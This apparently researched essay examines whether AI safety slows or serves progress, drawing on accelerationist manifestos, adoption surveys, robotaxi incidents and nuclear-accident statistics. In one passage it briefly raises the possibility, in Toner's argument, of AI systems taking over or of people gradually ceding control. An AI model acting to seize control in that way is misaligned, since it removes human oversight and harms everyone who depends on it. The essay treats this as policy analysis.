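# The case that AI safety serves progress: arguments, evidence and political uptake

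## What are safety advocates answering, and what do they claim instead?

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals nobody intended. It covers technical research, testing before release, and regulation. Both supporters and critics have often described it as a brake that trades some speed for some security. Since about 2023, many safety advocates (anyone inside or outside AI companies who publicly argues for more caution, testing or oversight) have dropped that description and argued instead that safety brings the benefits of AI sooner or keeps people from losing them.

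Safety advocates are responding to the abundance narrative, the view that AI will bring great growth, health and plenty, and that delay is therefore the main danger.

### The abundance narrative

Marc Andreessen, a browser developer who became a venture capitalist, gave the narrative its best-known form. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that everything good follows from growth, which can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he says, only technology can sustain growth forever. He thinks AI matters most because it is a "universal problem solver" that improves everything else. He measures abundance by falling prices, since a lower price works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that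 the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces and the rest goes to society.

The case against caution relies heavily on that last figure. If it holds for AI, a company loses very little from a rule that delays its product compared with what everyone else loses. The argument is sharpest in medicine. Andreessen argues that AI could prevent many common kinds of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it existed, a form of murder.

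Marc Andreessen's manifesto lists enemies, which he says are ideas and not people. They include existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and de-growth. The list therefore groups an engineer who tests a chatbot before release with a campaigner who wants a smaller economy. *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) says he would have had a powerful argument about the risks of slowing down if he had stopped before the list. *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* (404 Media) accuses him of fighting a strawman, on the grounds that most reasonable people like technology and the dispute is over who gets a say in its use.

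As 404 Media pointed out, Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle at the time, and he linked to two of the movement's pseudonymous leaders. It stands for effective accelerationism, the best-known label for accelerationists, who hold that AI should advance as fast as possible with little or no regulation. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, traces the movement to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos" and treats it as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley.

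In effective accelerationism's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from physics and have little to say about medicine or prices. They claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy and turn it into entropy. In their account, life is one such arrangement, intelligence grew out of it, and companies, states and markets are larger organisms of the same sort. They then borrow the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. From this they infer that a civilisation should adapt faster the more its parts can vary and compete, and that regulation slows it down by suppressing variance.

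The argument is weakest where it moves from what the universe favours to what people ought to do. A reader commenting on the post illustrated this with a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because her nutrients are due back in the ecosystem. Evidence that caution protects human lives and incomes should matter to Andreessen, because he calls the machinery of markets and technology pro-human. But Jezos and bayeslord profess no particular allegiance to biological life, and someone who shares that view could accept every fact in the safety advocates' case and still be unpersuaded.

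The narrative reached politicians early. Within a day of the manifesto, *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (Axios, 2023) reported that Andreessen had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and would be a star guest at Schumer's next forum on AI. By February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, was pressing a version of the narrative on other governments in Paris. Andreessen's firm re-released its podcast episode on the manifesto on January 1, 2026. In September 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described a new wave of online attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston, a critic of the industry, thinks that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying the attacks, and that the arguments behind them have gained influence in the White House.

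The accusation is that AI will save lives and create wealth, and that caution delays AI, so the lives it would have saved and the wealth it would have created during the delay are lost. Advocates who say that safety serves progress agree that AI will bring these benefits. They either deny that caution delays AI on balance or dispute the unstated assumption that the benefits will come in any case and only their timing is in question.

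### Where the reply comes from

The oldest strand predates the quarrel by two decades. In *Existential Risks*, a philosopher's survey of ways humanity might destroy itself, Bostrom (2002) argues that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has too many independent powers and too little surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could destroy humanity. Bostrom thinks people can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

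Bostrom called the resulting policy differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Vaccines, sensors and protective gear should come before new biological weapons, and defences against nanobots should come before many powers have nanobots. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it. The policy did not oppose AI as such, and in the same pages he argued for getting superintelligence early, reasoning that its dangers will have to be faced at some point anyway and that it would help with the other risks.

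Others have since looked for precedents for the idea and ways to apply it. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attack impractical. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made the idea a principle for innovation policy. They argue that a society can favour a technology because it reduces the risks of another or replaces it at lower risk, and they cite low-emission technology as a precedent. Nielsen (2024) asks how a liberal society could bring its institutions, above all its markets, into line with the principle. The question is fair because markets reward what sells, and a defence against a pathogen that does not yet exist has few buyers.

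Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and is firmly in favour of progress, made a second argument. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, a 2023 post for The Roots of Progress, he tells fellow enthusiasts for progress that safety is one of its achievements, alongside wealth. Early cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation. Engineers and doctors learned from each disaster and fixed the cause, which worked, but only after people had died. In the twentieth century societies did more of this work in advance, through drug trials and building codes. On this view, designing safety mechanisms for AI would be part of progress in AI, just as inventing the seat belt was part of progress in cars.

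Crawford recommends an attitude he calls solutionism, which means eagerly looking for risks in order to solve them. He contrasts solutionists with complacent optimists, who dismiss the risks, and defeatist pessimists, who want to stop. He also gives a political reason for solutionism, which is that people are already worried, and if nobody offers them a plan under which AI development continues, they will adopt some other plan and AI "could end up like nuclear".

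But he does not think more safety is always better. He complains that concern for safety has stunted nuclear power, delayed lifesaving treatments and stopped useful clinical trials, and that opponents of any new technology use it to attack that technology. His history also has a limit that he does not dwell on. People could develop seat belts by trial and error because each crash left plenty of people alive to study it. Bostrom had listed the futility of trial and error among the defining features of existential risk, so if some AI failures are existential, the record of cars and X-rays is a poor guide to them.

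Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, added the third strand in May 2025. Her essay ran in the magazine AI Frontiers as *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) and on her Substack, Rising Tide, as *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*. It takes its terms from Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), which contrasts dynamism, a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with stasis, a regulated world that prizes stability and control. Andreessen, on the other side of the debate, also names Postrel among the "patron saints" at the end of his manifesto.

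Toner concedes much to the critics. She sees stasist tendencies in several ideas popular in the safety community: that it would be better to have fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one; that access to dangerous technology should stay limited to a few actors; and that governments should license the training of frontier models (the most capable general models of their time). The idea she likes least comes from a later paper by Bostrom, the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", according to which a civilisation could survive certain inventions only with worldwide real-time surveillance.

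She then argues that advanced AI could itself end the open, experimental future that dynamists want, if a small group uses it to take and keep power, if AI systems take over, or if people gradually give up control. In her view, preventing catastrophe by concentrating power would not count as success. She thinks dynamists can support policies such as transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits, open models (with some friction before the release of the most capable ones) and differential technological development.

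The hard case for Toner is a technology so dangerous that only central control could contain it. She answers that if such technologies exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway, and that the risk from most dangerous inventions is likely to depend on how society handles them. She offers no evidence for this judgement. But her essay improves the debate by asking what kind of safety to have, whereas Crawford and his opponents mostly argue about how much. The kind matters because an audit and a licence can hinder progress to very different degrees even if they prevent the same accident.

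### Five claims

Safety advocates have used these and other materials to build at least five answers to the charge that caution leads to loss of life and wealth. Each answer relies on a different mechanism.

- *The adoption claim*: people and firms will use AI widely only if it is safe and reliable, because those who distrust a product leave it alone.
- *The backlash claim*: a serious accident would turn the public and lawmakers against AI, and their reaction would stall the whole industry, careful companies included.
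- *The capability claim*: research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, also makes the system more useful, and so pays for itself.
- *The defence-building claim*: protective technology, if people build it fast enough, lowers the risk without anyone having to stop building; Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, is the best-known version.
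- *The rivalry claim*: safer AI helps the United States compete with China, because governments, armies and foreign customers can rely on it.

Any of these claims can be true while the rest are false. Hospitals might refuse unreliable AI even if no accident ever led a legislature to act. The claims also do not all support the same policies. If unsafe products do not sell, or if alignment pays for itself, companies have reason to supply safety without being required to, so an accelerationist can accept both claims and conclude that no law is needed. But buyers do not pay to protect third parties, and a model that helps a stranger build a pathogen may be an excellent product for all its other customers. The backlash claim gives the industry some reason to protect third parties, since one company's accident could bring rules on every company, but no single company has reason to spend enough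 on preventing it. The defence-building claim adopts Bostrom's proposal to speed up protective technologies but leaves out his proposal to slow dangerous ones.

### Three strengths of "compatible"

People who say that safety and progress are compatible can mean three things, and evidence that establishes one may be irrelevant to the others.

Safety advocates may mean only that safety sacrifices little of AI's benefit. *Keep The Future Human*, for example, favours closing off AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous, and argues that "huge utility" would remain in narrow tools, passive systems that answer questions, and general systems at human level. Supporting such a claim requires measuring what society would give up, in money, months and missed cures, and comparing it with the total benefit. Accelerationists will say that most of the benefit would come from the AI that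 the essay wants to close off.

A bolder meaning is that a world with safeguards ends up with more of AI's benefits than a world without them. Rao (2026) puts it this way in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Showing that safeguards cost little does not establish this claim. It requires a comparison of the same technology with and without the safeguards, or before and after a rule, and some reason to think the safeguards made the difference. The fact that safe industries are often large and rich is not enough, because the prosperity may have come first. Crawford himself observes that people demand more safety as their lives become safer.

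The remaining possibility is that safety raises the benefit up to a point and lowers it beyond. A little arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose AI's benefits, once they arrive, are worth the same amount every year until a horizon *H* years away, and that society has a probability *q* of getting them safely. Launching now yields *qH* in expectation. Waiting *d* years, and using the time to raise the probability to *r*, yields *r*(*H* − *d*). Waiting pays if

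*r*(*H* − *d*) > *qH*.

With a horizon of 50 years and a 90% chance of success, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance to just under 92%. On the same assumptions, a delay of more than five years is never worthwhile, even if it removes the risk entirely. With a horizon of a thousand years, the one-year delay needs to add only about a tenth of a percentage point. The calculation counts only the loss of AI's own benefits, and including other losses from a disaster, such as the lives of people now alive, would justify longer delays.

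Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models this trade-off in far more detail. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This is the most careful version of "delay costs lives", and it still allows for a pause. It also counts only the interests of existing people, who have short horizons because they will die anyway. When he posted the paper online, Bostrom warned that it leaves out the perspective of minimising existential risk, along with other important factors. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

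Finding the point where further caution starts to do more harm than good requires evidence from several levels of caution, because comparing some caution with none cannot locate it. If Andreessen is right that *any* deceleration causes deaths, even a little caution does more harm than good. One sound case of a delay that saved more lives than it lost would refute him, but it would not be enough for a legislature to judge whether its next rule falls before or after that point.

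## Does distrust of unsafe or unreliable AI hold back its use?

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep The Future Human*, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the main barrier to wider use of AI systems is that people "simply don't trust" them. In the testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he dismissed the supposed tension between safety and productivity as an industry talking point. He blamed companies for building one system to do everything and replace whole workers. He wanted them to make tools for particular purposes instead, such as mathematics or keeping a calendar, and wanted an independent agency to test each system before it went on sale.

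Aguirre is right only if distrust is what keeps people from using AI and an outside test can remove that distrust. Many people tell pollsters they distrust AI, but neither condition follows from that.

Other advocates make the claim for poorer countries. *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) calls the trade-off between safety and development a false dichotomy. "Global Majority" is a name for the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), written for the Brookings Institution, uses M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, as its main evidence on adoption. According to the paper, M-PESA came to be widely used because its institutional backing and strong security reassured users.

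That is plausible, but they do not compare M-PESA with a less secure rival, and a cheap way to send money by phone might have spread anyway. They also remark that public trust in AI is already high in these countries because people have seen tangible benefits. If so, distrust cannot be holding back much there, and usefulness produced the trust. Their argument about losses may be better. They report that a ransomware attack in 2022 cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP, which a poor country can ill afford. (Their figure for Africa must be wrong, since the $4.12 billion they give for the cost of cybercrime in 2021 is nowhere near 10% of the continent's GDP.)

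### When a little more reliability decides the matter

The adoption claim is easiest to defend for jobs with many steps, where a mistake has serious consequences. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out the steps of a task without a person directing each one, has to complete 50 steps, and any error spoils the job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the job 60.5% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, it completes the job 95.1% of the time.

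Now let a finished job earn the user $100 and a spoiled one cost $300. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the user's average gain in dollars is

100*p* − 300(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. The first agent loses $58 a job on average and the second earns about $80. Nine-tenths of a percentage point per step turns a product that nobody should buy into a valuable one.

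The threshold depends heavily on what failure costs. If success earns *G* and failure costs *L*, the user breaks even at *p* = *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss falls from $300 to $10, break-even falls to about 9%, so either agent is worth having. Someone who asks a chatbot for a first draft or a dinner idea loses little when the answer is bad, and can sensibly use it every day even with hardly any trust in it.

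The calculation assumes that errors occur independently at each step and that the agent never notices and corrects them, though real agents sometimes correct their errors. It also leaves out harm to third parties, which the user has little reason to consider.

Even when failure is expensive, the weaker agent can be worth using if a person checks its work every ten steps and catches errors, as long as the checking is cheap. At 99% reliability per step, the agent has a 90.4% chance of succeeding over ten steps, well above the threshold.

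Firms have been limiting how much their AI agents do on their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, of whom 86 had a system in use or in a pilot. Of those systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another writes bug reports for engineers and cannot change the live system.

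When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners about their priorities, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, while 17% put compliance first and 3% governance. So practitioners do regard unreliability as their biggest obstacle, but they treat it as an engineering problem, and few seem to be waiting for an outside agency to solve it.

The sample leaves out firms that tried an agent, found it unreliable and gave up, which are the firms that matter most to Aguirre's argument. The study also ended in November 2025, and its teams were using models such as OpenAI's o3, which later models have far surpassed. The study is good evidence that unreliability limited how much firms let AI do alone, but weak evidence on how many firms stayed away from it altogether.

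### What firms say is stopping them

Most American firms were not yet using AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms were using it in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Their figures come from a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those asked.

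The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports the state's results from the same survey, including why some firms had no plans to use AI in the next six months. Of these firms, 63% said AI did not apply to their business, 22% cited lack of knowledge, 22% cited worries about privacy or security, 13% thought the technology was not mature enough, and 7% thought it was too expensive. North Carolina's rates of AI use are very close to the national ones, so its firms' reasons for not using AI may well be typical too.

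In Europe, legal and privacy concerns seem to deter more firms from using AI than doubts about its usefulness do. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), reports Eurostat's 2025 data on firms with ten or more employees. Of those that decided against AI after considering it, 70.31% lacked the expertise, 53.61% were unsure of the legal consequences, 52.72% feared breaching data protection and privacy, and 17.79% said AI would not be useful to them.

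Much of the difference probably comes from which firms were asked. The Census Bureau asked every firm without plans to use AI, while Eurostat asked only firms that had at some point considered using it. A builder who has never thought of a use for a language model has no reason to worry about how it would handle his customers' data. Distrust seems to matter later, when a firm has found a use for AI and begins to consider the risks.

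Even then, the European answers do not clearly support the safety advocates' case. A firm that is unsure of the law might want clearer rules or fewer rules. Euronews (2026) reports that EU policymakers are trying to simplify the rules on AI and data protection and remove overlaps, which is closer to fewer rules. The most common complaint is a lack of expertise, which safety tests would not fix.

### Use grew anyway

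AI use has grown quickly among Americans who say they do not trust it, which is a harder problem for the adoption claim. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) is based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults in March, and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) on a web survey of 3,270 adults in May. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey, also from May.

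| Share of US adults who | Earlier | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| use chatbots | 33% (2024) | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| used a large language model in the past week | 52% (early 2025) | 65% | Rainie and Anderson |
| have used AI to research a topic | 37% (2025) | 51% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% (2025) | 21% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
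| trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% | Gallup |
| expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (2025) | 55% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Polls differ on how many people use AI. Pew found that half of adults never use chatbots, while three months later Elon University found that two-thirds had used a language model in the past week. Pew also changed its wording between 2024 and 2026, but all the pollsters found that use had grown.

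As use rose, however, trust in what AI tells people barely moved, and trust in businesses fell from its 2025 level but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels. People's opinion of AI's effects clearly worsened. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive answers in each. In Pew's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Opinion can also turn quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46% of Americans favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

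Young adults fit Aguirre's argument least well. In Pew's February survey, 66% of people under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those over 64, yet the under-30s were also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Gallup found that the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in a year. If general distrust kept people from using AI, young adults should use it less than people over 64 do.

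Distrust may still have slowed the rise in use. The best evidence comes from non-users. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don't people use chatbots?*, found that 45% of non-users gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy as a major reason, and 54% gave concern about their personal information. Since non-users are 51% of American adults, doubts about accuracy are a major reason for about 23% of all adults not to use a chatbot. Better accuracy would persuade fewer than that to start, because people could give several reasons, and the most common major reason, at 60%, was lack of interest.

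The break-even calculation explains much of this. The most common use Pew recorded is searching for information, where a wrong answer often wastes only a minute or two. Mistakes in medical advice can be more serious, yet a fifth of adults told Pew they ask chatbots for it. Perhaps many of them check the answers or ask only about minor matters, but the survey doesn't show whether they do.

A Quinnipiac University poll asked about reading medical scans, where mistakes can do serious harm. Respondents were told to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% wanted only a human, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes this as a sign of distrust. People might also sensibly want both because each can catch mistakes the other misses. Either way, proof of reliability would persuade most people to accept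 AI alongside a doctor, but very few to let it replace one.

### Would a certificate help?

Aguirre's remedy is testing by an independent agency, and experiments on certification labels give it some support. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. Labels telling people that an AI system had passed an audit raised their trust in it and their willingness to use it. The effect was stronger where the stakes were high, which is consistent with the break-even sum. The interviews suggested that a label can calm worries about data more easily than worries about the system's performance.

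Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found in *In Seal We Trust?* that the trust seals they tested generally made no difference, but did raise trust among participants who trusted the institution behind them.

That condition is hard to meet in the United States. Pew's February survey found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lack confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. A federal seal might therefore reassure fewer buyers than Aguirre hopes, even though 74% told Quinnipiac that the government is not doing enough to regulate AI. A private certifier, perhaps one of the new AI insurers or assurance firms, would first have to earn a reputation.

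Both experiments also measured what people said about imaginary or unfamiliar products, and people who say in a survey that they are willing to use a product may not pay for it. A seal should help most where buyers cannot tell good products from bad, which economists call a market for lemons, but people can often judge a chatbot by trying it.

### Two robotaxi companies

Driverless taxis, which can kill when they fail, offer evidence from behaviour. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and later admitted giving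 federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept operating and grew. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even so, California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later it was still driving on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

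Cruise's failure and Waymo's success are weak evidence that customers' trust depends on safety. Passengers did not desert Cruise. A regulator took away its permits, partly because of what the company had told officials, and General Motors gave the cost of expansion and growing competition as its reasons for leaving. Waymo had also started earlier and had a very rich parent company.

The Cruise and Waymo cases are better evidence that a company can need its regulator's trust to operate than that customers' distrust holds back adoption. In a business that needs a permit, the regulator has to trust the company before any customer can. Cruise lost that trust and had to stop its whole service, while Waymo, with a long record of few injuries, lost the use of only the roads where its cars had driven badly. Few uses of AI need such a permit, so a company that sells a chatbot or a coding agent has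 less to lose from a regulator's doubts.

### Does talking about safety lower trust?

If distrust does limit use, safety advocates may be adding to the problem, since they spend much of their time telling people that AI is dangerous. Sizov (2026), in *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*, reports that in August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said warnings by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had contributed to the American backlash against AI, especially against data centres. Baker urged Amodei to be a more positive advocate for his industry.

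Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, draws another version of the charge from the history of airline advertising. He cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules that kept any hint of danger out of their advertisements, including mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work. In the 1980s, amid hijackings and bomb threats, Pan Am ran a campaign insisting on its safety and security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino concludes that Amodei, by constantly linking Anthropic with safety, implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe.

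Popp's rules show only what airlines thought would frighten passengers, not whether it did. Pan Am's story doesn't show that the campaign hurt the airline, because the Lockerbie bombing would have hurt it whatever it had advertised. Airlines that leave mechanics out of their advertisements also still employ them, so these examples bear at most on what a company should say to nervous customers and give it no reason to test less.

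Customers may also differ in what they want to hear about safety. Gioino herself reports Amodei's view that putting safety first has reassured Anthropic's corporate buyers. A bank about to give an AI agent access to its accounts has to estimate the damage a failure could do anyway, so a warning about that damage is unlikely to shock it.

Amodei answered his critics in a series of posts on X. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him denying that his message had been disproportionately negative and pointing to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on AI's benefits. He attributed public distrust to decades of scepticism about corporations, with AI only the latest target. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet kept their big promises. He added that people no longer believe talk of curing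 cancer, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

The polls support part of this. When Pew first asked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, 37% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI, about twice as many as were more excited than concerned. Warnings from AI executives can hardly have caused that. But concern has since risen by 15 points, which a long-standing distrust of corporations does not explain. Warnings might account for some of the rise, and so might fear for jobs, which Gallup found had grown over the past year.

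Amodei's warnings do not seem to have earned him much personal trust, whatever their effect on opinion of the industry. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab. More than three in four did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, while roughly 70% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to do so. If a reputation for caution won public trust, fewer respondents should have distrusted Amodei than Altman or Zuckerberg.

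Supporters of the abundance narrative argue that people will trust AI once it has benefited them, the reverse of the order Aguirre describes. Diamandis (2026), in *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem*, asked his followers on X how technology companies could regain trust, and endorsed the reply that they should show results in health, housing, education and the cost of living rather than offer "safety pledges".

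An OpenAI employee gave the best reply to that, in an exchange Constantin reports. She pointed out that the pharmaceutical industry produces advances all the time and remains among the least trusted industries. People also judge companies by their prices, their lobbying, their secrecy and who ends up with the power. Her example also partly supports Aguirre. Many people who distrust drug companies still take their medicines, and one reason may be that a regulator has checked the drugs, so they do not have to rely on the company's word.

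## Did accidents end the growth of nuclear power?

People who distrust an industry may keep buying from it and still vote to restrict it. According to the backlash claim, a serious AI accident would lead so many people to vote for restrictions that the whole industry would stall. Nuclear power is the precedent usually cited for this claim.

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the most common version of the argument. The full text appeared in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. According to the article, more than half of Americans wanted nuclear power to expand in the early 1970s, before the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). The article links Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor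 construction worldwide, and adds that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. It argues that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust in the same way and let China overtake the United States.

CNAS expects a disaster to bring heavy regulation of AI, but it does not conclude that AI needs such regulation. It recommends keeping the expertise of the government's AI Safety Institute, collecting reports of AI incidents in one place, and agreeing with companies in advance on who does what in an emergency.

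Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, prefers to compare a possible AI disaster to the Hindenburg, a German passenger airship that burned in New Jersey in 1937. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), he calls a "Hindenburg moment" for AI "very plausible" because commercial pressure pushes companies to release tools they have not tested enough. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* quotes his view that airships were "a dead technology from that point on", and cites The Economist's reporting that heads of AI companies fear a Chernobyl of their own. But aeroplanes were already overtaking airships by 1937, so travellers lost little when they abandoned airships. Nuclear power is a more useful comparison because it had a large market to lose.

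### Where the 72% and the 90% come from

The article gives only "statistical analysis" as the source of its 72%. Both figures probably come from a 2012 study by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who used a logit model, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to explain why countries build nuclear plants. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that Fuhrmann found serious and statistically significant effects for both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If he is the source, the article misstates his first result, because the 72% would be a fall in the chance that a country builds, not in the amount of construction. His model would count a country that starts ten reactors the same as a country that starts one.

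Csereklyei, an economist, measured the amount of construction and got a different answer for Three Mile Island. She took 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and recorded the generating capacity, *S*, on which each began work each year. Her main equation is, in simplified notation,

log *S*ₜ = *a* + *b* log *S*ₜ₋₁ + *c* log *E*ₜ₋₁ + *d*·Lucens + *f*·TMI + *g*·Chernobyl + country effect + error,

where *E* is the country's energy consumption. Each accident variable equals one in the years when the accident might have affected construction and zero otherwise. (Lucens was a Swiss reactor that failed in 1969.) The coefficient for Three Mile Island came out at −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. For Chernobyl it was −0.82, or roughly a 56% fall in new construction, and adding a steady time trend reduced that to about 42%. Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy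 policy*, the published version, again found a worldwide effect for Chernobyl and none for Three Mile Island.

Her percentages are rough. At least half of her observations include no reactor starts, and because zero has no logarithm, she added one megawatt to every figure, an arbitrary choice that affects the size of the coefficients. To choose how long each accident's effect lasted, she ran 30,504 regressions for every country, one for each combination of durations, and kept the best fit. This makes the effects look more certain than they are. In the best fit for South Korea, Chernobyl held the country back until 2005, although South Korea was building at a good rate while most countries were not.

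Chernobyl probably reduced reactor construction in much of the world, though by an uncertain amount. Three Mile Island does not appear to have done so outside the United States, but Csereklyei found that it had a very strong effect within the country, lasting until her data end in 2009.

### American orders collapsed before the accident

On March 28, 1979, a pump failed at one of Three Mile Island's two reactors. A relief valve opened as designed and then stuck open. The control panel did not show this, so the operators did not realise cooling water was escaping, and about half the core melted. Hardly any radiation got out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Don’t let nuclear accidents scare you away from nuclear power* (2020) puts the average dose for the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of a chest X-ray. It also reports that American support for nuclear energy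 fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979.

Public opinion therefore changed much as the backlash claim predicts, but orders for new reactors had collapsed years earlier. The reactor counts below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
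| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

American utilities ordered 108 reactors in the three years to 1974 and 13 in the four years after that. They had cancelled 124 orders by 2003, 53 of them before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) emphasize this in *Three Mile Island*, putting the share of cancellations before the 1979 accident at 40%. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, report that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

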